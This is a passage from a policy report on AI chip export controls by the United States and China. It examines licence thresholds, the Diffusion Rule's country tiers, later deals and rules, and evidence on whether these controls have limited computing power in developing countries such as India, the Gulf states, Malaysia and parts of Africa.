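Motives have to be judged country by country. A complaint is more credible when the government can name what it was refused and would accept the same rule for its own exports. Cuba can name the filtration tanks and reagents it was refused. Russia's case is much weaker, because it cited access to technology in Geneva as a reason to regulate nothing, and its own suppliers are under sanctions for reasons unrelated to any rule on autonomous weapons. China has a real complaint about access to American chips, but that doesn't make it a disinterested advocate for Africa. Many of the governments that voted with China probably agreed with the text and saw no reason to annoy a large lender and trading partner. The record doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and the same is true of small allies of the United States that voted no.

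India is the hardest to judge, because it demands access in Geneva but voted in New York against the paragraph complaining that suppliers deny access. India has belonged to three of the four supplier groups since 2018, so the paragraph criticised arrangements in which it takes part. It also had little reason to support a Chinese initiative, especially one about inclusive clubs, when China has for years opposed its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These reasons explain the vote better than the possibility that India argues for access only when doing so helps to keep weapons rules narrow.

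India's own statements are fairly consistent. *Statement by India on the Thematic Debate* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) supports technology transfer for peaceful uses "where possible" and in the next sentence calls it imperative to regulate transfers of dual-use goods effectively. India also sponsors a resolution on science, technology and disarmament, which it presents as a call for more cooperation on peaceful uses. The Assembly adopted the 2024 version without a vote, so neither Washington nor Beijing saw a reason to oppose it. India seems to accept export controls as long as it helps run them, and to object to new rules that others might use to restrict it. The position is sincere, but India already belongs to most of the export control regimes, unlike most of the 105 governments that voted for China's text.

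## How do AI chip export controls reach countries they do not target?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its 2022 controls on AI chips with China in mind, but they have since reached buyers in much of the world. American law still applies to a chip when it is made in a foreign factory or passes to a foreign owner. BIS also keeps extending the controls to countries from which dealers might send chips on to China. No developing country helps to run these controls, whereas India accepts export controls that it does help to run.

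### Which chips need a licence

American regulations rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16).

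The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gives the thresholds used by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A chip enters the most restricted class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split one large processor into several small ones to stay under the TPP limit and sell them together. The H100 easily meets both tests, with a density of about 19. A second class with lighter rules covers chips somewhat below these figures, and BIS gives easier terms to chips not designed or marketed for data centres, including most gaming cards.

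Neither threshold depends on what the buyer wants the chip for, so a licensing officer can judge only by the destination and the customer.

### Foreign factories and foreign owners

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's H100, but American export law still covers it. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American design software or machinery, so a Korean firm that sells its own AI chip to Vietnam may need permission from Washington, just as Nvidia does.

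BIS extended this reach in January 2025 to chips bound for any country. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the extension in November 2026, when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The extension lets BIS control foreign-made chips bound for a new country simply by adding that country to its list, as it did with Brazil, but it does not require a licence for every sale.

The rule also limits alternatives to American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably broken American rules in making its Ascend AI chips, so anyone who used them without permission risked a penalty. The same month, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later.

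The controls can also affect companies that design their own chips. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the foundry can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule gives foundries fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A start-up in São Paulo could therefore need an American licence to receive a chip it designed itself.

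US controls on AI chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. An exporter needs a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates it. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note on the guidance by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where such buyers may be located.

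This requirement is aimed at Chinese companies, but it also affects their customers. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, and local firms that rent from it will have access to fewer top-tier American chips than an American cloud company could offer. They can switch suppliers if another serves the same country at a similar price.

### From one country to dozens

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to send advanced chips to China or to certain blacklisted companies. They also covered the machines that make such chips. BIS said it feared that the Chinese military would use AI for weapons design, intelligence and faster decisions, and that the state would use it for mass surveillance.

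Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links that fell outside the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by changing the technical thresholds. The October 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries in three existing groups, except for a few close partners. BIS had drawn up these groups for other purposes: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes.

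As a result, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all needed licences. Egypt and the Gulf states were in the missile group, a list that the United States had kept since the era of India's rocket engine and now used to restrict sales of processors for language models. BIS had a reason to watch most of these countries for resale to China, but it had not accused them of reselling. Honest buyers mainly faced delay and uncertainty.

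### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export the most restricted chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination. Lawyers soon called the resulting groups of countries tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: ten members of the European Union, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow the rules. The tier included no country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia, South-East Asia or the Middle East, and it also left out Poland and Portugal.

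The third tier was China, Macau and the other countries under arms embargo, and BIS would normally refuse applications to export chips to them. Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo are under embargo because of wars or repression at home, so the rule treated a university there the same way as a laboratory in Beijing.

About 150 countries made up the middle tier. Their buyers could get the chips in several ways, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured the limits on each in total processing performance (TPP). One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so dividing a limit by that number gives its equivalent in H100s.

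| Provision | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Authorised national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Authorised national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

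The figures are equivalents, since a newer chip with a higher TPP would use up a limit faster. Applications within the country cap had a presumption of approval, but BIS would refuse further applications once licensed sales reached the cap. Small orders needed no licence, so they did not count towards the cap, which covered only licensed sales.

At roughly $30,000 a chip, 1,700 H100s cost about $50 million, more than almost any university in a developing country could spend in a year. But the small-order exception required the exporter to ship directly to the final owner, and sales through distributors did not qualify. Small buyers in small markets often depend on local distributors, so some of the customers the exception was meant to spare could not easily have used it.

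An "authorised national operator" was a data centre company based outside the embargoed countries that had passed a security review covering, among other things, its business with Chinese military or government bodies. Its chips did not count towards the country cap. Large companies from the first tier could obtain a single worldwide authorisation, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside that tier and 25 per cent in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of that power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Kenya, more than all Kenyan buyers could have obtained under the country cap.

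BIS also controlled model weights, the trained numbers that make an AI model work. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applications to send them outside the first tier would normally fail. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one, because anybody could already download something as good. BIS placed no new limits on using an American model through an app or a programming interface, so a bank in Lagos could have gone on using the best American chatbot, though not from a copy on its own servers.

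### How tight the cap was

BIS promised in the rule that middle-tier countries could develop any model "short of the frontier". A rough calculation supports this for the first years. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed during training, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The 49,900 chips of a full country allowance would reach 10^26 operations in about two months, while the 1,700 chips of the small-order exception would need nearly five years.

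However, no country would have put its whole allowance into one cluster. The cap was also the same for every country, so it allowed far fewer chips per person in populous ones. Iceland and India were both in the middle tier, where the ordinary cap allowed one H100 for every 8 Icelanders and one for every 29,000 Indians.

The country cap would also have become tighter over time. BIS set the allowance for authorised operators to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, to match the growth it expected in the largest clusters, but kept the country cap at 790 million. The cap was initially larger than one authorised company's allowance in a country, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that allowance.

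Most poor countries would have run into other limits before reaching the cap of 49,900 H100s. A data centre with that many chips draws some 60 to 80 megawatts, more than some small African states can spare from their grids. The cap mattered mainly to India, Brazil, the Gulf states and South-East Asian countries with large data centre plans.

### The security case

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had got around controls on China by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The following month, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about the destination of servers worth about $390 million, some of which had gone on to Malaysia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median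 of 140,000. The median is nearly three times the number the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country.

Chinese companies did not always need to smuggle chips, because they could legally rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore lawfully buy chips and let a Chinese customer train models on them. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that officials suspect of selling such access. The suspicion is unproven, and much of this kind of business was legal before November 2026.

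The known cases of diversion involve a few trading hubs, while the Diffusion Rule covered about 150 countries. Covering them all made some sense, because a dealer shut out of Singapore can move to another port, much as Iraqi buyers shopped around in the 1980s. A worldwide licence requirement would at least have let BIS see where the chips were going.

Preventing smuggling is a weaker explanation for the caps, because a front company could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, and several could each have done the same. BIS presented the caps as a way to limit diversion and encourage buyers to accept security conditions, but it also said they were meant to preserve the US technological lead. It set even the allowances for authorised national operators about 12 months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

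This makes it hard to see middle-tier countries as accidental victims of controls on China. Much of the paperwork was a side effect of efforts to stop chip diversion, but the ceiling was meant to keep the largest clusters out of countries that had not satisfied Washington, whether or not anyone suspected them of helping China.

### Objections and withdrawal

The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association expected little harm in 2025, but warned that in later years very large data centres might be delayed or scaled down, which would favour foreign firms. This was a fair assessment. The shared public pool of about 18,700 AI processors that the Indian government announced in January 2025 would have fitted under the cap even if all of them had been H100s, but private plans for hundreds of thousands would have exceeded it.

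Gulf governments mostly bargained. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, while its national security adviser lobbied in Washington for easier access to chips. African governments had less to offer. They objected most clearly by supporting China's resolution at the United Nations, six weeks before the rule. Brazil's sharpest complaints about American chip rules came only in November 2026, when BIS put the country on the licensing list.

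These objections probably mattered less than those of American chipmakers and European allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Buyers in the middle tier had faced possible caps for four months but never had to comply with one.

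### What has applied since May 2025

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. Exporters were unsure which parts still applied, and Greenberg Traurig warned that the pause in enforcement covered less than some of them assumed. For example, the requirement for companies with Chinese parents dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

The administration replaced published caps with deals. On 15 May 2025, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At full size it would use more than sixty times as much electricity as all the H100s a country was allowed under the old cap. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia.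 In February 2026 India and the United States promised in a joint statement to increase trade in AI processors. The exemption that BIS gave the Emirates in July 2026 followed the same approach.

A deal can give a country far more than the Diffusion Rule would have, but other countries cannot look up the terms and apply for them. Under the rule, a Kenyan company would have had a published allowance and a presumption of approval. It is now better off because it needs no licence for most purchases, but BIS can change that by issuing a new list, and Kenya cannot offer $1.4 trillion in investment to negotiate a deal of its own.

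In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to reach more countries. He asked groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, which the government would then help to sell. The programme suits a ministry that wants a working service better than a developer that wants to buy American chips to train its own model or combine with Chinese software.

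The controls on China itself loosened for a time. A BIS rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to check each shipment before it left. Chinese buyers could then apply for a chip at about the level of the H100 with some hope of success. Ten months later, a Brazilian buyer had to apply for the same class of chip.

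The rule of 19 November 2026 is now the main text. Besides the new requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, Morrison Foerster describes two changes that matter to third countries:

- BIS restored the older licence requirement for the three country groups of 2023, so exporters again need licences for places such as Vietnam and Egypt.
- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese or other embargoed parents.

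The limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A data centre in Malaysia may rent 700 to a Chinese customer without crossing it. If it rents out 800, new chips for the site need a licence for this reason too, even if the other tenants are Malaysian hospitals. Linked data centres count as one, and existing sites above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Some operators will probably turn away large Chinese customers, which could leave cheaper capacity for local ones or make the next data centre too risky to finance.

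Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. This could help an honest applicant from a listed country, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict. A lender deciding whether to finance a data centre in Thailand can't assess Lutnick's judgement as easily as a published number.

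Members of Congress have mostly pressed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing power under export law. The November rule achieved part of the same goal by regulation. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, proposed that exported chips include a way to check their location. Honest buyers might gain, because proof that the chips had stayed in Jakarta would remove the usual reason for requiring a licence. But they would also have to accept American monitoring of equipment they own, and India objected to something similar when it bought its Cray.

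Pressure has continued since the rule came out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips involving Nvidia. BIS therefore faces more political risk from approving a bad sale than from delaying a good one.

### China's list

China has begun to build a similar control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by the American research centre CSET, shows that the list already covered battery manufacturing, where China leads the world.

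Across all fields, China's draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for 26. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Another ban would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The government says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

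The exemptions are wide. The state news agency Xinhua quotes the commerce ministry as saying that most AI technology could still leave China freely. The proposal treats the common ways of supplying AI abroad as follows:

| How the technology leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Already public as open source or in academic papers | No control |
| Restricted model used through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
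| Small version of a restricted model running on a user's own device | No control |
| New open-source release, or a data centre that a Chinese firm builds and runs abroad | Automatic licence, almost at once |
| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

The controls would most affect customers such as a foreign ministry or bank that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own machines, perhaps to keep its data at home. For now, such a customer can usually download an open-weight model instead, since many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. If they stopped publishing their best models, the ordinary licence would matter much more. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, so the government would see each one before release, although it promises not to delay them.

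China also plans to give its partners favourable terms. The ministry promised easier exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, and said it supports AI development in the Global South. Poor countries may find this easier than an American deal, because joining an organisation costs less than pledging a large investment. But access would still depend on a relationship with the supplier, which China objects to in its own resolutions at the United Nations.

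China's draft has not yet denied anyone an AI model. Its only immediate effect is that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies with the ministry before sending them abroad. But the draft makes it harder for a developing country to rely on Chinese technology in case the United States refuses a licence. Both governments have left remote use of models largely open to ordinary foreign customers, and both have sought control over who may install the most sensitive models on their own machines, though BIS dropped its control on model weights in November.

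## Have chip controls kept developing countries short of computing power?

Developing countries have far less AI computing power than rich ones, and much of the gap existed before American export controls reached them. It is harder to establish whether the controls have since widened it, because cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret and BIS says little about individual licences. Most of the evidence is counts of data centres and the history of a few large projects.

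### The census of cloud regions

Cloud companies rent out computing power from groups of linked data centres called regions. Customers have to choose a region, so the companies' websites list the chips each one offers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used these listings to make the first world map of AI computing power that anyone can rent. In October 2023 they recorded which Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, each region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered.

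They found 187 regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of them, including 49 in China or the United States. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest model, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on their territory, because the newer models suit training, while the older V100 is mainly good for running finished models.

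| Group | Best chip available | Countries and territories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| Compute South | V100 (2017) | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa |
| Compute Desert | None | All the rest | Kenya, Nigeria, the Emirates, Norway, Spain |

The labels "Compute South" and "Compute Desert" describe where six companies installed their chips, and those locations only partly match countries' wealth. Taiwan is in the Compute South, although its factories make nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. Norway and Spain are in the Compute Desert, but a Spanish developer can easily rent computing power in France.

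The census does not count chips, so a region with fifty A100s counts the same as one with fifty thousand. The researchers' ten interviewees, who included people from the cloud companies, would not give quantities. They agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip, so counting chips would likely make the gap look bigger. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters, government supercomputers and smaller cloud companies. These omissions matter a good deal for India, whose public programme rents from companies outside the six covered.

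The same researchers counted again in 2025 with nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough for training. Some of the increase comes from the wider count. The only African country on the list was South Africa, and the only South American one was Brazil. Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023 but were no longer on the list, perhaps because providers retired the old chips or the researchers stopped counting them. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European ones six, according to The Decoder.

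The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. According to its paper *The geography of AI compute*, the nine providers account for more than 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud services. In a newer dataset, the OECD sorts chips into four tiers and rates the V100 as able to adapt and run models but not to train them. The dataset still doesn't show how many chips any country has.

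### A gap older than the controls

The researchers took their census just before the United States extended its licence rules for these chips beyond China and a few other destinations. A cloud company could have installed A100s in São Paulo, Nairobi or Jakarta without a US licence, but none of the six companies had done so. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that export controls explain the missing H100s in China but not the old chips elsewhere. The Gulf may be an exception, since Nvidia had disclosed in August 2023 that some Middle Eastern customers needed licences.

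Their interviewees pointed to habit and economics. The first big cluster of AI developers was in the United States, so cloud companies put their training chips there. Developers elsewhere could use those chips remotely with little loss of speed, so there was no reason to install training chips in every country. Distance matters more for running a finished model, because a voice assistant becomes annoying if its server is an ocean away. Companies therefore spread older chips closer to users. If this account is right, much of the gap would remain even if every export control were repealed.

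Ordinary data centres offer a rough check, since most of their servers contain nothing that needs a licence. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, low- and middle-income countries other than China had 16 per cent of the world's capacity in co-location centres, which rent space to many companies, in June 2025. These countries had 19 per cent of the world's economic output, so their share of capacity was roughly in line with their income, though they have 65 per cent of the world's people.

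The same countries, however, held 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, far below their share of output. Export controls may be a small part of the reason. But Brazil, India and Mexico needed no American licence at the time and could have bought many more supercomputers if their research budgets had allowed it.

### India

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.1 billion), subsidises start-ups' and researchers' use of chips that private companies install. The first round of bids, in January 2025, covered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s. By March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). That total would still have been within the Diffusion Rule's country cap, equivalent to 49,900 H100s.

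Indian buyers did not need American licences because India was not in the country groups that BIS controlled from 2023, and no licence refusals or delays have been reported. Chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2025 that companies had installed about half of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then. The lag probably reflects the usual time needed to order and install chips.

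Since then, India has had too few users for its chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official saying in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government plans to encourage the companies to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world. It will also buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 chips, to guarantee their owners an income.

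Official figures also suggest that chips are idle. According to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August. All 38,231 chips running together would use that up in about ten days. But the total probably omits the separate grants to companies building large models, since one of them, Sarvam AI, was promised 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours. The official's remark is therefore better evidence of idle chips than this calculation.

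Price is not the obvious obstacle to greater use. India's government advertises computing time at about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour, though according to veda.ng, an independent website, this is near the price of entry-level chips. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees. Slow approvals, a lack of training data, or a mismatch between the chips offered and those people want could also keep use low. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing power gets cheaper without public money, and that India should spend more on collecting text and speech in its own languages.

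Private plans are larger. The data centre firm Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's trade report *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*. That is nearly twice the country cap, even before adjusting for newer chips' higher ratings. Yotta might still have got them as an authorised national operator.

### The Gulf states

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best test of the effect of licensing alone, because they have plenty of money and electricity. In the census, the Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, and Saudi Arabia had one region with V100s.

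In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were delaying large chip export licences for the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Washington mainly wanted the Gulf's AI companies to avoid Chinese suppliers. G42, the leading Emirati firm, sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

Microsoft has since said that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in its own data centres in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that licences in September 2025 let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. By total processing performance (TPP), those equal about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s.

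Two months later, the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 GB300s for each of G42 and Humain. A GB300 has at least twice the rating of an H100, so each company's allocation was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s, well above the old cap for a whole country.

Green reports in *Sovereign AI* that Humain plans 11 data centres totalling 2,200 megawatts and had hoped to have 50 megawatts running by the end of 2025. American approval came in November, which left very little time. This is the clearest case of chips being withheld from developing countries other than China. The United States withheld them deliberately, to change the buyers' dealings with a rival. The restriction lasted about two years for the largest orders and ended once Washington was satisfied.

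### Malaysia

In 2023 Malaysia had only one cloud region with GPUs, and it offered V100s. Many data centre companies have since moved into Johor, the state opposite Singapore, which has cheaper land and power. Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced Malaysian cloud regions, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). In December 2023 the Malaysian group YTL announced a partnership with Nvidia worth about $4.3 billion, and its campus in Johor is designed for 500 megawatts. A site of that size could power at least six times the number of H100s that the country cap allowed.

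No licence was required before 19 November 2026, so none was refused. The new rule is only two weeks old, so it is too early to learn much from decisions on applications.

Export controls on China helped bring some of these chips to Malaysia, because Chinese companies went there to rent what they could not buy at home. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was planning an AI hub in Malaysia worth about $2 billion. The following year the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers flying there with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented Nvidia servers. Malaysia could lose some of this computing power through the rule meant to close that loophole. Chips located in Malaysia are also not necessarily available to Malaysians, which is a further reason to read the census with care.

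Malaysia's government has tried to reassure Washington. Since July 2025 it has required anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or transshipping them through it, to give 30 days' notice and get a permit.

### Cassava's data centres in Africa

Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has the best-known plan for AI chips in Africa. In 2025 it announced plans for about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, with roughly 12,000 to follow over three to four years there and in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It put the cost at up to $720 million.

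If all 15,000 chips had gone to one country, they would have used less than a third of the old cap. South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco are not on the American lists, so Cassava needs no licence to send chips there, but it does need one for a site in Egypt. Nobody has reported a refusal.

Cassava also benefits from having its headquarters in London. Because Zimbabwe is under an American arms embargo, a rival run from Harare would need a licence even for a data centre in Johannesburg. Few African companies face this side effect of the controls, and many more would struggle to raise $720 million.

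### Money, power, skills and memory

A modest cluster's power needs can be calculated from figures in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a study of data centres in the Global South. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,024 chips draw up to 1.3 megawatts. Cooling and other losses raise that to about 2.4 megawatts in a typical company data centre in a hot climate, or 1.6 in an efficient new one.

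Two megawatts is a small load for most national grids, and at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour it would cost about $3 million a year. The chips alone, at $30,000 each, cost $31 million. First-year interest on a loan of that size is under $2 million at 6 per cent and over $6 million at 20 per cent. In a country with high interest rates, finance can cost twice as much as electricity, even at African power prices.

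Electricity becomes the main limit for larger sites and where grids are unreliable. Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya in 2024 that was to begin at 100 megawatts, around 4 per cent of the country's peak demand. If the power fails every afternoon, the operator has to burn diesel or leave very expensive machines idle. Evaporative cooling also takes water, and by the same study's figures the 1,024-chip cluster would use 20 to 35 million litres a year, which is a problem in a dry city.

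The World Bank adds that too few local firms may want computing time to keep a cluster busy, and that engineers who can run one often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Even India, with its large software industry, has had difficulty finding users for 38,000 chips, so smaller economies are likely to find it harder.

A shortage of memory chips has made this worse in 2026. Supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, whose forecast Android Authority reported in December 2026 in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Big cloud companies can secure supplies by signing contracts years ahead, which a university in Accra cannot do. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Most people in poor countries would use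 AI on a phone in that price range, so the loss could affect far more of them than the chip rules do, even though no government has banned the sale of cheap phones.

### Delay and uncertainty

Chip controls can do harm even when no licence is refused. A data centre earns nothing while its owner waits for a licence, but interest on its loans still accrues, and the chips are closer to obsolete when they arrive. Lenders know this, so even the possibility of a licence requirement can raise the cost of a project or stop it.

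Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the US Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. The requirement came in November 2026. Until then, buyers could not know what its terms would be or when it would start.

The final text also leaves much unsettled. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the limit on serving customers with Chinese parents also applies when a data centre later changes its use, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The firm says that BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind are contestable. Anyone financing a site in Johor must therefore consider its past tenants as well as its future ones.

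Nobody has published a list of cancelled projects, so it is unknown how much investment this has deterred. *An Open Door*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that controls aimed at China could keep developing countries from building their own systems and push them towards Chinese suppliers, but it names no country that lost chips in this way. The World Bank lists regulatory uncertainty among the things that deter investors, but mostly means host countries' own laws on data and cloud services. Delay did real harm in the Gulf, and uncertainty has plausibly done some in South-East Asia. Neither is a good explanation for the shortage of computing power in Kenya or Nigeria, where no licence was required and no draft rule was known to be pending.

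### Renting, Huawei and falling prices

Developers can rent computing power instead of buying chips. A developer in Nairobi can rent H100s in Europe or the United States, and American export rules allow this for nearly everyone without a Chinese parent company. Even so, poor countries rent very little. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84 per cent of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 2 per cent, and low-income countries almost nothing.

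The trade statistics behind these shares miss most of the business. They record $8.3 billion of exports, about 4 per cent of the revenue of the three biggest American providers, and leave out small flows between pairs of countries. But the shares are so lopsided that better data would probably not reverse them. Export controls covered hardly any of this trade, so the likely reason for the imbalance is money. In the World Bank's example, Amazon charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with eight H100s, or about $12 per chip, which is roughly eight times the lowest bid in India.

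Huawei's Ascend chips would be the obvious alternative for a country that Washington turned down, but so far few have left China. Epoch AI (2026), an industry research group, assigns all of them to Chinese customers in its estimates because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, and BIS has warned foreigners that using Ascend chips may break American law. CSIS counted only two of the 22 models that Chinese laboratories built alone in 2025 as trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's chips seem to do better at running models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the newest ones handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Foreign buyers could benefit from that once there are chips to spare.

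Falling prices have helped most. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same performance cost 0.04 cents a question. A clinic network that asks a thousand such questions a day would have seen its daily bill drop from $300 to 40 cents. For such users, chip controls hardly matter as long as the model remains available and the internet connection holds.

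### Why cheap use does not mean cheap training

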